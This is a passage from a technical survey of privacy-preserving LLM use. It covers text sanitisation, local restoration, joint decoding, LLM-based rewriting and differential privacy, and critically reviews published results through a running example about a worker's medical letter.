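A mapping table cannot repair reasoning based on a false value. For example, if epilepsy replaces Marta's real illness, her letter will contain an argument about seizures that the table cannot correct. Random replacement is even harder to reverse, since it changes ordinary words throughout the text and usually leaves no table. In both cases, recovering the meaning requires writing a new answer from the provider's answer and the private text.

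One option is to use a language model inside the trust boundary. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) gives such a model the original prompt, the revised prompt, the remote answer and a plan listing which details the program kept, generalised or removed. The model should replace generalised details in the answer with the specific originals, and leave out removed details that do not help. It should preserve the remote model's conclusions unless the private text clearly requires a correction. In Marta's case, the task would require knowing that the argument about seizures applies only to epilepsy. A small model may lack that knowledge, and a model that has it may be able to write the letter without remote help.

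### What the restorer has that an attacker lacks

The user's restorer and an attacker who reads the sanitised text and the answer both have to infer what the original said. If the restorer can do this from those two texts alone, so can anyone with an equally good model. Restoration is therefore safe only to the extent that it relies on something the attacker does not have, such as a key, a mapping table or the original text.

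Differential privacy makes this argument exact, because its limit on what an attacker can infer from the noisy text also applies to a restorer on Marta's machine that reads only that text. To do better, the restorer has to use her original letter or a record of the noise.

In *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, the restorer (GPT-4o mini or Llama-3.1 8B) has no such advantage and has to guess the scrambled words from the noisy prompt alone. The models recovered ordinary words much more often than sensitive ones, which tend to be rarer. But the provider can run the same models on the same text, so the method protects only words that are hard to guess. In Marta's letter, "sclerosis" is easy to guess after "multiple", especially with "neurologist" in the same sentence.

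### A local model that edits the remote draft

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Hide and Seek (HaS)*, trained two small models to run on the user's own device:

1. The Hide model replaces names, dates and similar details. In one training example, "FBI" becomes "CIA" and "Washington DC" becomes "New York City".
2. The provider translates, polishes or summarises the sanitised text.
3. The Seek model reads the sanitised text, the provider's version of it and the original text, then writes the matching version of the original.

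Because the Seek model writes a new text, it can correct the grammar around a restored name, which table lookup cannot do. Chen and colleagues exclude tasks that depend on what the hidden words mean, such as looking up facts or continuing an article. For example, if "CIA" replaced "FBI" in a question about the FBI's powers, the answer would describe the CIA's powers.

The researchers also tested whether the models' weights would help an attacker who lacks the original text. They trained one attack model from scratch and started two others from the Hide and Seek models. Against the smaller Hide model, the protection scores for the three attacks were 0.312, 0.315 and 0.321 (higher means worse recovery). The weights gave the attacker no advantage, which suggests that the Seek model depends on having the original text. But the score compares whole texts, including words the program never hid,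 so it does not measure how many names the attacks recovered.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InferDPT*, apply the same idea to text with random noise:

1. The user's machine replaces each token of the document at random, usually with a similar one, and deletes tokens outside a list of 11,000. The writing instruction crosses the trust boundary unchanged.
2. GPT-4 continues the noisy document.
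3. A smaller local model reads the original document and GPT-4's continuation, then writes its own continuation using whatever fits.

In one example, the original document is about a man who has waited 19 years for a visa. GPT-4's continuation describes a woman who swings between hope and frustration. The local model changes the woman to a man and keeps the rest.

Tong and colleagues gave the system the first 50 tokens of each text and asked for the next 100. The table shows MAUVE scores, which range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely generated texts resemble human writing. The local model was Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters.

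| Text | GPT-4, original text | Vicuna alone | InferDPT, ε = 1 | InferDPT, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.671 | 0.197 | 0.542 | 0.587 |
| Wikipedia | 0.453 | 0.158 | 0.245 | 0.274 |
| Scientific papers | 0.736 | 0.366 | 0.359 | 0.395 |

Tong and colleagues call the quality comparable to GPT-4's, which is fair for the news results. On scientific papers, however, the remote draft barely helped, and at ε = 1 Vicuna did slightly better without it. InferDPT beat GPT-4 on coherence, but that score measures how similar the continuation is to the opening, so repetition also raises it, and none of the scores measures factual accuracy.

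InferDPT works with an ordinary API and needs no help from the provider. Its restorer has the original text and keeps its output on the user's machine, so any leak comes from the noisy document and the instruction. Privacy budgets add up when several words reveal the same secret, and 50 tokens at ε = 3 have a total budget of 150. Tong and colleagues argue instead that privacy risks do not accumulate, because each token receives noise only once.

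A newer test casts doubt on whether the remote draft helps. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) used school maths problems with every number hidden from the remote model. The remote model drafted a solution, and a local model edited it using the original problem. With a local model of 0.5 billion parameters, 35.7 per cent of the edited answers were correct, compared with 41.0 per cent when the local model worked alone. With 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 57.8 and 67.0 per cent. These local models are much smaller than Vicuna, and masked numbers differ from random noise, so the result does not refute InferDPT. It does show that an editing system should be compared with its own local model working alone as well as with the remote model.

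### One vector in place of the deleted words

In the designs above, the user's machine recovers the meaning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyRestore*, have the provider's model do it. Before the service opens, the provider lists common types of sensitive detail, such as "black stools". It identifies the attention heads most closely related to them. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that control how much each earlier word influences the next.) It then trains a "restoration vector" for each type, a list of numbers that pushes those heads towards the state they would have had with the detail present, and gives all the vectors to its users. A request then takes four steps:

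1. The user marks the sensitive spans, and a small local model assigns each one to a type.
2. The user's machine deletes the spans and adds up their vectors, giving more weight to the spans that seem more important. It scales the sum to length 1 and calls the result Z.
3. It adds random noise N and sends R = Z + N with the remaining text.
4. The provider changes the output u of each chosen head h to u + ‖u‖ · Rₕ, where ‖u‖ is the length of u and Rₕ is the part of R for that head. The model then writes its answer.

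If multiple sclerosis were on the list, the provider would receive Marta's letter with a gap where the illness was named, and one noisy vector. Sending a single vector also hides how many spans she deleted. The method cannot restore her name, because the vectors represent general types of detail.

The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly.

| Dataset | Spans deleted | PrivacyRestore | Original text |
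|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (DDXPlus) | 33.6% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Medical (NLICE) | 27.1% | 62.2% | 80.3% |
| Legal (SLJA) | 24.9% | 35.5% | 69.6% |

The vector recovered 94 per cent of the lost accuracy on the first dataset, 66 per cent on the second and 24 per cent on the third. The system produced text at 64 to 78 per cent of normal speed.

The privacy budget does not grow with the length of the text. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the noise limits the ratio of probabilities to e^(2ε) no matter how many spans the user deletes. But this limit can still be large. At ε = 10, it is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

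Zeng and colleagues also rely on keeping the model's weights and the choice of heads secret, so that someone who steals a message cannot repeat the restoration. This does not protect the user from the provider, which has both and runs the restorer itself. Only the noise stops the provider from learning the deleted details through the restorer. The provider also reads the answers. The deleted wording appeared in about 3 per cent of them, but if the model gives the correct diagnosis, the provider learns it even when the answer does not mention the symptoms.

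### Training the provider's model to read noisy text

Li, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Large Language Model Services*, train the provider's model to cope with noise. Their method, RAPT, is for users who want to adapt a model to a task such as sorting reviews. The user puts the same 40 arbitrary words, called plain tokens, in front of every training text. The user's machine then adds noise to words of chosen parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, leaves the other words unchanged and uploads the result. The provider then trains the model to do the task and to predict the original plain tokens from their noisy versions. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

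L = L_task − Σᵢ log pᵢ(kᵢ),

where L_task measures errors on the task, kᵢ is the i-th plain token and pᵢ(kᵢ) is the probability that the model gives it. The second part is small when the model assigns high probabilities to the correct words.

Li and colleagues call this "privatized token reconstruction", but it does not recover any of the user's own words. Training the model requires giving the provider the correct words, and sending the user's words would reveal them. After training, the provider discards the part of the model that predicts plain tokens. When Li and colleagues tested RAPT on text generation, the user's machine restored the real names from saved word pairs, which are in effect a mapping table.

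RAPT also replaces each chosen word only with another of the same part of speech, such as a noun with a noun. The table shows how accurately BERT, an early language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative when trained with prefix-tuning, a lightweight training method.

| Share of words replaced | Ordinary noise | Same part of speech | With reconstruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 49.2% | 55.4% | 56.4% |
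| 45% | 60.7% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| 5% | 71.5% | 84.7% | 84.8% |

(The replacement rates are estimates for ordinary noise. Without noise, accuracy was about 91 per cent.) Most of the gain comes from the restriction on parts of speech. With the strongest noise, even the full method is only slightly better than guessing between two labels. RAPT does not always help. With a different model (T5) and training method, it scored 77.4 per cent under the weakest noise, compared with 85.6 per cent for ordinary noise.

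*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, PPFT, that sends no text to the provider. A small encoder on the user's machine turns each token into an embedding. The machine then averages the embeddings in groups of four, adds noise and sends the noisy averages to the provider, which trains its model to answer from them.

Yoon and colleagues compared PPFT with PrivacyRestore at matched privacy budgets, using datasets from the same three collections and a remote model with 8 billion parameters. PPFT averaged 73.1 per cent correct and PrivacyRestore 63.4 per cent, so PPFT is now the better-supported choice for a provider willing to retrain its model. Without noise, PPFT reached 92.9 per cent, so the noise lowered its accuracy by about 20 points. With a remote model of 1 billion parameters, PPFT was still better on average, but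 PrivacyRestore scored higher on one of the medical datasets.

In an example from Yoon and colleagues, an attack on the noisy averages reconstructed a 27-year-old man with pancreatitis as a 28-year-old woman with asthma, but recovered the final question about the likely diagnosis word for word. One example is weak evidence of safety. In PPFT, as in PrivacyRestore, the provider's model has to extract enough meaning from the noisy input to answer correctly, so noise that hid everything from an attacker would also keep the model from answering correctly.

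### Two models that choose each word together

In joint decoding, the private text stays on the user's machine and a local model reads it. The remote model reads only the public part of the request, such as the question. Both models give a probability for every possible next token, and the system combines them:

p = α · p_remote + (1 − α) · p_local.

Suppose Marta's letter has reached the words "because of my", and α is 0.3. The remote model gives "health" a probability of 0.60 and "multiple" 0.01, while the local model gives them 0.05 and 0.80. The combined probabilities are 0.215 for "health" and 0.563 for "multiple", so "multiple" is the likely choice. The system adds the chosen word to the letter, and both models then predict the next word.

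Either the provider or the user's machine can combine the probabilities. If the provider does, it receives the local model's probabilities at every step. If the user's machine does, the provider receives only the chosen word, which it needs to continue.

Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding*, tested both arrangements on medical questions that the models could answer only with a private passage. Working together, two Llama models answered 66.4 per cent correctly, compared with 50.1 per cent for the better of the two alone. For two Qwen models, the figures were 59.6 and 44.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues then measured the leaks with an audit method called DecodeLeak:

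| Measure, with no defence | Provider combines | User's machine combines |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence in the top-100 lists, Llama | 68.5% | 58.8% |
| Private evidence in the top-100 lists, Qwen | 56.6% | 43.0% |
| Words of the private passage that an attack recovered, Qwen | 41.1% | 39.2% |

For each question, Zhang and colleagues marked the phrases in the passage that the answer depends on. They then pooled the local model's 100 most probable tokens from every step of the answer. The 68.5 per cent is the share of tokens from the marked phrases that appear anywhere in this pool, not the share of the private text that an attacker rebuilt. An answer can have up to 256 steps, so the pool can be very large, and it does not show which tokens came from the passage. Some medical words would probably appear in it even without a leak, because the question is about medicine.

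The last row of the table is closer to a reconstruction attack. Zhang and colleagues gave the remote model the question and the lists, and asked it to reconstruct the private passage. Its versions contained about 40 per cent of the passage's words, though these may include common words and words it could have guessed from the question. However, the attack used a simple prompt, so a better one might recover more.

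Their defence, CoVeil, chooses which local probabilities to upload at each step. For the Qwen pair, it cut the share of private evidence in the lists from 56.6 to 13.7 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. It achieved this even with its privacy weight set to zero, when it uploads at most one probability per step, for the word that the full combination would choose. Most of the improvement therefore comes from not sending the rest of the list.

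The 13.7 per cent figure also understates what the provider can learn, because it counts only the uploaded probabilities and the provider still sees the chosen words. When the user's machine combined the probabilities, those words alone exposed 43.0 per cent of the evidence. CoVeil lowered this only to 40.4 per cent, and accuracy fell by three points. A stronger setting lowered it to 25.6 per cent, but the models then answered only 20.2 per cent of questions correctly, which is worse than guessing among the four options.

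### Limiting what the answer reveals

Some joint systems also leak words that never appear in the answer. In speculative decoding, a small local model drafts the next few words and a large remote model accepts or rejects them. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether they can transfer $5,000. The local model, which has read the bank statement, drafts "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it". The remote model rejects the draft and answers that the transfer depends on the balance, but the provider has already received the figure. When Yuan and colleagues hid six-digit codes in documents and asked for them, this kind of system never gave a code in its answers, but it sent the complete code to the provider in 5 of 48 sessions.

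Their own system, ADLER, sends only the answer itself:

1. The remote model reads the text that the user has approved for sending and predicts up to eight tokens ahead. For each position, it returns its 64 most probable tokens.
2. The user's machine adjusts these probabilities with the help of the local model and chooses each token itself.
3. At the first token that differs from the remote model's prediction, or after eight tokens, the machine sends the answer so far and asks the remote model to continue.

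Rejected words and local probabilities never leave the machine. Yuan and colleagues prove that, apart from timing, the provider learns nothing about the private text beyond what the approved text and the answer reveal. In their test, no version of ADLER sent a code to the provider outside the answer.

The answer can still contain private details, so ADLER keeps a running total of how much the private text influences it. Let p be the probabilities that come from the remote model's reply and μ the adjusted ones. Each token adds a charge of

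Σₓ μ(x) · ln(μ(x)/p(x)),

where the sum covers every possible token x. The charge is zero if the private text changes nothing. If the adjustment raises one word from 1 to 50 per cent and scales down the others equally, the charge is about 1.6 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). The machine weakens its adjustments to keep the total for the answer within a budget.

For a random six-digit code, a budget of 4 nats limits the provider's chance of guessing it to 34 per cent. Limiting the chance to one in a thousand requires a budget of 0.006 nats. A budget of 16 nats guarantees no protection, because the code contains only 13.8 nats. The budgets add up over multiple answers about the same document.

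The table shows the results on the maths problems with hidden numbers. The remote model had 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Correct with 0.5B local model | Correct with 1.5B local model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model alone, numbers hidden | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Local model alone | 41.0% | 67.0% |
| ADLER, 16 nats | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| ADLER, no limit | 83.4% | 85.2% |
| Remote model writes a program | 69.1% | 69.1% |
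| Remote model, full problem | 91.8% | 91.8% |

Without a limit, ADLER is almost as accurate as sending the full problem, but its answers use the real numbers in their working, so the provider still sees many of those numbers. With a limit of 16 nats, it is far less accurate than the local model alone. On questions about private documents, it never significantly beat both the remote model alone and the local model alone in the four main tests with the smaller local model. ADLER is therefore most useful when the document contains secrets that the answer does not need to mention, and it would be a poor choice for Marta's letter, which has to name her illness.

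ADLER also needs the provider to return token probabilities and continue from a partial answer, and the provider should keep its earlier work in memory to avoid repeating it. Software for running open models offers all three features, but commercial APIs currently offer only some. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens.

The program in the table reveals nothing beyond the masked problem. The remote model writes a short function with a named input for each hidden number, and the user's machine runs it on the real values. This method was less accurate than unlimited ADLER, mainly because 258 of the 900 programs ran but gave a wrong answer. For Marta's question about pay, the function multiplies her salary by 0.9, so her machine would get £34,560 without sending the salary anywhere. She should run it without network access, because code written by the provider's model could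 otherwise send her salary back.

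## Rewriting the whole text with a language model

Replacing words one at a time leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Even with all five spans hidden, Marta's job still identifies her to colleagues, and "neurologist" still hints at her illness. A rewriter, which is a language model that reads the original text and writes a less revealing version, can change these clues along with the five spans:

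> I do inspection work at an industrial site. I have a long-term health condition, and my doctor wants me off night shifts. Write to my manager asking for day work, and explain how to work out my pay if it fell by a tenth.

This version reads naturally, but no mapping table can reverse it. The remote model will write about "a long-term health condition", and Marta or a model on her machine has to restore the name of the illness.

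Some clues do not look like personal details. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment about walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the shark was part of the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, so it reveals where the writer lived. Another writer mentions being 9 when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. Either statement reveals the writer's age, so a detector that finds only one of them has a recall of 50 per cent but still leaves the age exposed.

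Writing style can also identify people. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, list sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of small words such as "of" among the clues. They write that classifiers routinely identify authors with over 90 per cent accuracy from a few paragraphs. Identifying someone this way requires other texts by the same person, so the risk matters most for text that someone publishes or sends from an account without their name.

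### Rewriting by hand

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can rewrite text themselves to hide personal facts from a language model. They used 32 synthetic online comments, each of which let a language model infer one fact about the writer, such as age or occupation. They gave each of 240 Americans four comments to rewrite and told them which fact to hide in each. A rewrite succeeded if a language model could no longer infer the fact.

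The participants succeeded in 28 per cent of cases. ChatGPT, given the same information and one simple instruction, succeeded in 50 per cent. Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, succeeded in 24 per cent when it used placeholders and 12 per cent when it used broader terms. Rescriber's rates cover only the comments in which it found something to replace (78 per cent, or about 25 comments), so 24 per cent probably means six successes. With so few comments, the participants' lead over the placeholder version could be due to chance. Rescriber also targets explicit details rather than hints.

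Many rewrites failed because they changed the wrong words. One comment said that an MBA had opened doors "career-wise & personally". Deleting "career-wise" did not hide the qualification, but changing "MBA" to "my degree" did. A taxi driver's comment about "driving them around" still revealed the job after a participant changed the phrase to "gave them rides".

Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Some rewrites used more than one.

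| Strategy | Share of rewrites | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 60% | 37% |
| Deletion | 33% | 63% |
| Generalisation | 19% | 67% |
| Added ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| False or irrelevant information | 10% | 58% |

The success rates are higher than 28 per cent because the researchers picked similar numbers of successes and failures. The result for ambiguity comes from only 14 rewrites, so the order of the best four strategies means little. Paraphrase was clearly the worst, which makes sense because it changes the wording but usually keeps the clue.

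### A loop of guessing and rewriting

The simplest automatic procedure gives a local model a single instruction to remove private details. Like the participants, the model may miss the words that matter. Staab and colleagues addressed this by having one model find the clues for another:

1. A guessing model reads the text, infers attributes such as age, sex and location, and explains its reasoning.
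2. A rewriting model receives those inferences and deletes, generalises or changes the words behind them.
3. The guessing model tries again on the new text, without seeing earlier versions.
4. The loop ends when the guesses fail or after a fixed number of rounds.

In Marta's letter, the guessing model might infer a nervous system disorder from "neurologist", and the rewriting model would change the word to "doctor". The guessing model might next infer the shipyard from "crane inspector".

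After three rounds, a language model attacker's accuracy at guessing personal attributes fell from 66.3 to 45.3 per cent. The loop protected the text better than Microsoft's commercial anonymiser and kept it more useful. Weaker models gained less from extra rounds, and Yi-34B improved little on two of the four attributes examined in detail. The strongest versions used GPT-4, which users can't use as a rewriter if they distrust its provider. The loop also stops when one particular model fails to guess the attributes, but a better attacker may still succeed.

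### Searching for the best edits

*Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes NaPaRe, a program that takes one private detail at a time and searches a tree of possible rewrites of the sentence. Each branch either deletes the detail or makes it vaguer. A local model writes several candidates for each branch, and a second model scores them. The program explores high-scoring branches more often, but still tries some it has explored less. It moves to the next detail when a version scores high enough or the program reaches its computing limit.

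The main privacy test used dialogue sentences paired with personal facts. A classifier checked whether each fact still followed from the rewritten sentence, and higher scores mean better protection. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 61.0 per cent with a single instruction and 93.0 per cent with tree search. Rewriting each detail once in turn, without search, scored 91.4 per cent, so most of the gain comes from handling the details separately.

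The search did produce more fluent text, with a perplexity of 152 against 252. Huang and colleagues also report much greater overlap with human rewrites, 73.68 against 34.48 per cent. These overlap scores are suspicious because they equal simple fractions (14/19 and 10/29), as do those for the other search settings. Averages over many sentences would rarely do this, so the scores may come from a single sentence.

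An attacker who knew the algorithm and tried to work out the original words from their probabilities recovered 3.07 per cent of the changed tokens. The test did not measure attribute inference, and it gave the program the private details in advance. Finding those details automatically was much harder, with an F1 score of at most 43 per cent. On court cases, rewriting every sentence lowered a classifier's accuracy in predicting the judgment from 82 to 48 per cent, so the edits removed facts that mattered to the task.

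### Training a model to hide style

A search takes time for every text. Shi and colleagues instead train a model with 3 billion parameters to rewrite a text well in one pass. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several versions of a text, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring versions more likely. Versions score higher for keeping the meaning, length and required format, and lower for repeating names and places from the original.

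For the final part of the score, the program compares each version's style with a store of earlier texts. If the style is unusual, the score favours a more common one, and otherwise it encourages variety. The attackers in the test were classifiers that tried to identify the author or the author's gender. The table shows their F1, and a lower F1 means better privacy.

| Text | Attacker's task | Trained rewriter | Three other rewriting methods |
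|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Pick one of 10 authors | 0.51 | 0.66–0.68 |
| IMDb reviews | Pick one of 10 authors | 0.49 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Tweets | Identify gender | 0.36 | 0.50–0.60 |

The trained rewriter was better in all three tests, and a classifier could still tell positive reviews from negative ones about as well as with the other methods. But random guessing among ten authors would score about 0.10, so the rewritten reviews still reveal a lot about who wrote them. Marta would gain little from hiding her style, because the remote model writes the letter to her manager in its own style.

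### PAPILLON: a clean request and a local answer

The remote model does not need a disguised version of Marta's whole letter if a shorter request will do. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, give a local model two jobs:

1. It reads the user's prompt and writes a new request without the private details.
2. The remote model answers that request.
3. The local model reads the original prompt and the remote answer, then writes the final answer.

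For Marta, the request might be "Write a polite letter from an employee asking to move to day shifts for medical reasons." The local model would then add her name and illness to the letter and calculate her pay. The provider would still learn that an employee has a medical reason to avoid night work.

Li and colleagues tested this on real ChatGPT prompts containing job applications, company information and quoted emails. The local model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the remote one was GPT-4o mini. Software tried many wordings of the local model's two instructions and kept those that best balanced quality and privacy. The final answers were at least as good as the original ChatGPT answers for 85.5 per cent of prompts, and 7.5 per cent of the private details leaked into the requests.

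Both figures come from a language model judge. To assess quality, the judge compared the two answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie and so as a success. To check the judge, people separately compared answers from a small Llama 3 model working alone with the original ChatGPT answers. When the judge had rated the Llama answer as at least as good, people agreed in 65 per cent of cases. To assess privacy, the judge looked for each listed detail in the request. Each prompt contained about three of these details, so 7.5 per cent is roughly one leaked detail for every four or five prompts. No attacker tried to guess the hidden details, so the 7.5 per cent does not include anything a reader could infer.

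### DP-Fusion: limiting what each word can reveal

None of these procedures limits what an attacker could learn from the rewritten text. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, add such a limit by controlling how the rewriter chooses each word. Thareja and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It works as follows:

1. A detector marks the sensitive tokens and sorts them into m groups, such as names, dates and illnesses.
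2. The program makes a public version of the text with every marked token blanked out. It also makes one version per group in which only that group is visible.
3. The rewriter starts a paraphrase. For the next token, it calculates the probabilities p_pub from the public version and pᵢ from the version that shows group i.
4. For each group, the program blends the two: qᵢ = λᵢpᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)p_pub. It picks the largest λᵢ between 0 and 1 that keeps qᵢ within a set distance of p_pub.
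5. It averages the blends, draws a token at random from the result and adds it to the paraphrase. Then it repeats steps 3 to 5.

The distance is the Rényi divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. At the setting used in the experiments (α = 2), it is

D(P‖Q) = ln Σₓ P(x)²/Q(x),

where the sum covers every possible token x. The program calculates it in both directions and requires the larger value to be at most αβᵢ, the limit for that group. The divergence never falls as λᵢ rises, so the program can find the largest permitted value by repeatedly halving the range.

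Suppose the paraphrase of Marta's letter has reached "because of my" and only two words can follow. The public version gives "health" a probability of 0.9 and "sclerosis" 0.1. With the illness visible, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The blend gives "sclerosis" a probability of 0.1 + 0.7λ, and the larger divergence is

ln(1 + (0.7λ)²/0.09).

With a limit of 0.10, the largest λ is 0.139, and "sclerosis" gets a probability of 0.197. With a limit of 0.01, the probability of "sclerosis" is 0.130. Above a limit of about 1.86, λ reaches 1 and the rewriter uses the private probabilities unchanged. If Marta's letter has five groups and the other four leave the public probabilities unchanged, the average probability of "sclerosis" at a limit of 0.10 is 0.119.

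The leaks from each token add up. For a paraphrase of T tokens, Thareja and colleagues give a total privacy budget for each group of

ε = T · ln((m − 1)/m + e^(4β)/m) + ln(1/δ),

where δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, set at 0.001. A letter of 200 tokens with five groups and a limit of 0.10 (β = 0.05) has an ε of about 15.6, which allows a probability ratio of almost 6 million. In the main experiments, ε ranged from 16 to 66. The formal guarantee is therefore very weak, and the case for the method depends on how well it resists actual attacks.

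### How well DP-Fusion resists attack

Thareja and colleagues measure this with a token-recovery game. The attacker receives the paraphrase and the original document with one group of sensitive tokens removed, and must pick the missing tokens from five candidates, so random guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The attacker also knows the method and has the rewriter's weights. The attacker's advantage is their success rate minus the rate they could achieve without the paraphrase.

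The strongest attack puts each candidate back into the document and chooses the one that lets the model best predict the paraphrase. The test covered names, codes and dates in 100 human-rights cases in which people had marked the sensitive words. Perplexity here measures how poorly each method predicts the original document, so lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
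| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Paraphrase with marked words deleted | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Prompt, most private setting | 8.44 | 28.7% |
| DP-Decoding, least private setting | 3.96 | 66.0% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.01 | 1.46 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.10 | 1.43 | 29.3% |

(DP-Prompt limits the scores that the model can give to tokens and adds randomness to the choice. The table shows the more readable of its two versions. DP-Decoding mixes the model's probabilities with an equal chance for every token.)

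DP-Fusion's perplexity of 1.43 is, as claimed, about six times lower than DP-Prompt's 8.44 at a similar attack rate, but DP-Prompt's output at that setting is largely gibberish. Deleting the marked words before paraphrasing is a more useful comparison, and it gives almost the same perplexity and attack rate as DP-Fusion. With 300 attacks per method, a difference of two or three percentage points could be due to chance. In a separate test, a model answered multiple-choice questions about the cases with 34 per cent accuracy after deletion, 38 per cent after DP-Fusion and 98 per cent with the original text.

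The 62.7 per cent shows that the rewriter leaked despite an instruction to protect privacy, although the same prompt also required it to retain all information. The 27.7 per cent after deletion cannot come from the hidden words, because the rewriter never received them. It probably comes from clues in the surrounding text and differences between the candidates.

DP-Fusion does better when a large share of the text is sensitive. On medical reports in which 56 per cent of the characters were private, similarity to the original was 0.63 with a limit of 5, compared with 0.50 for deletion, while the average attack success rate stayed at about 12 per cent. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time, so the attack was weak. Under the formula, a limit of 5 also allows an ε of 10 for every token, which guarantees practically no privacy.

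The guarantee assumes that all the secrets are in marked tokens and that one group does not reveal another. As with random replacement, it does not cover an unmarked word such as "neurologist". When Thareja and colleagues used automatic detectors instead of human markings, attacks on DP-Fusion succeeded 38 to 49 per cent of the time. With the better detector, the rate was 38 to 43 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for deletion, so DP-Fusion gave some protection to words the detector missed.

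DP-Fusion also has to run inside the trust boundary, and it needs the rewriter's full token probabilities and one extra run of the model for each group.

### CROSS-MAP: moving the text to another subject

Most rewriters try to keep a text's meaning, but CROSS-MAP, from *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (Mao and Zhao, 2026), replaces the meaning and keeps the structure. A local model rewrites the text to be about a different subject and records the changes in a dictionary. "The thief robs the bank" might become "the waiter wipes the table". If the remote model answers "the waiter" to a question about who did what, a second local model uses the dictionary to change the answer to "the thief".

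In a longer example, a passage about wisdom growing between the ages of 14 and 25 becomes one about machines improving between 300 and 1,800 operating hours. Training rewards the first model for writing fluent text that is far from the original subject and that the second model can convert back.

On questions about short passages, accuracy was 93.0 per cent with CROSS-MAP, 94.7 per cent with the original text, and 91.8 per cent with Hide and Seek, the earlier pair of local models. On average across four collections, CROSS-MAP left 3.1 per cent of sensitive spans unchanged, while Hide and Seek left 63.1 per cent.

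Mao and Zhao then tested an attacker that makes up to 50 guesses at each protected span. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

| Text sent | Financial reports | Biomedical text | General passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.4% | 36.1% | 15.7% |
| Hide and Seek | 35.3% | 34.7% | 14.6% |
| CROSS-MAP | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

With 10 guesses, the rates were 0.4 to 1.1 per cent for CROSS-MAP and 5 to 13 per cent for Hide and Seek. These figures are weak evidence of safety, because the attack usually failed even on the original text, which contained the answer. Anyone who reads the text can also see the 63.1 per cent of spans that Hide and Seek left unchanged.

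A test of attribute inference is more convincing because its attacker worked well on unprotected text. GPT-4 correctly inferred 71 per cent of personal attributes from the original comments, 47 per cent after Hide and Seek, 42 per cent after the guessing loop of Staab and colleagues, and 8 per cent after CROSS-MAP. An attacker with part of the dictionary can do better. When Mao and Zhao gave a trained attacker the mapping model and 10 per cent of the dictionary, its reconstructions of the general passages had a similarity of 0.33 to the originals, which rose to 0.87 with 90 per cent of the dictionary.

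CROSS-MAP suits tasks where the answer depends on how the parts of a text relate to each other, but is less suitable when the answer depends on the text's subject matter. On a task that asked for sentences using given concepts, coverage of those concepts fell from 93 to 89 per cent, and 19 per cent of sensitive spans remained readable. If CROSS-MAP turned Marta's letter into a violinist's request for afternoon concerts, the remote model could write a polite request but could not draw on relevant information about shift work and illness. Mao and Zhao leave sensitive emails and multi-message conversations to future work.

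## Testing whether an outsider can guess the replaced words

Differential privacy limits how much a noisy word can reveal, but it does not say how often a good guesser will be right. Researchers measure that with reconstruction attacks, and a weak attack makes almost any method look safe. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, therefore derive the best guess that is mathematically possible and build a practical attack from it. (Several of them also developed InferDPT.)

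### The best possible guess

Suppose random replacement has turned Marta's "multiple sclerosis" into "migraine". The replacement method is normally public, so the attacker knows the probability Pr(y|x) that each original word x would become the visible word y. The attacker also has an idea of how common each original word is, Pr(x). By Bayes' rule, the most likely original is the x that maximises

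Pr(y|x) · Pr(x).

No other strategy does better on average, because an attacker who sometimes picks a less likely word is right less often. The surrounding words, c, add a third factor, which measures how well they fit each candidate:

Pr(y|x) · Pr(x) · Pr(c|x,y).

The table works through an example with three possible illnesses and invented probabilities. The main clue in the surrounding words is "neurologist".

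| Original | How common | Chance of becoming "migraine" | Belief after seeing "migraine" | Fit with the other words | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 0.7 | 0.2 | 52% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.2 | 0.5 | 37% | 0.8 | 82% |
| Lupus | 0.1 | 0.3 | 11% | 0.1 | 3% |

Without the context, asthma is the best guess. Its product is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, out of a total of 0.27 for all three. Adding the context makes multiple sclerosis by far the best guess.

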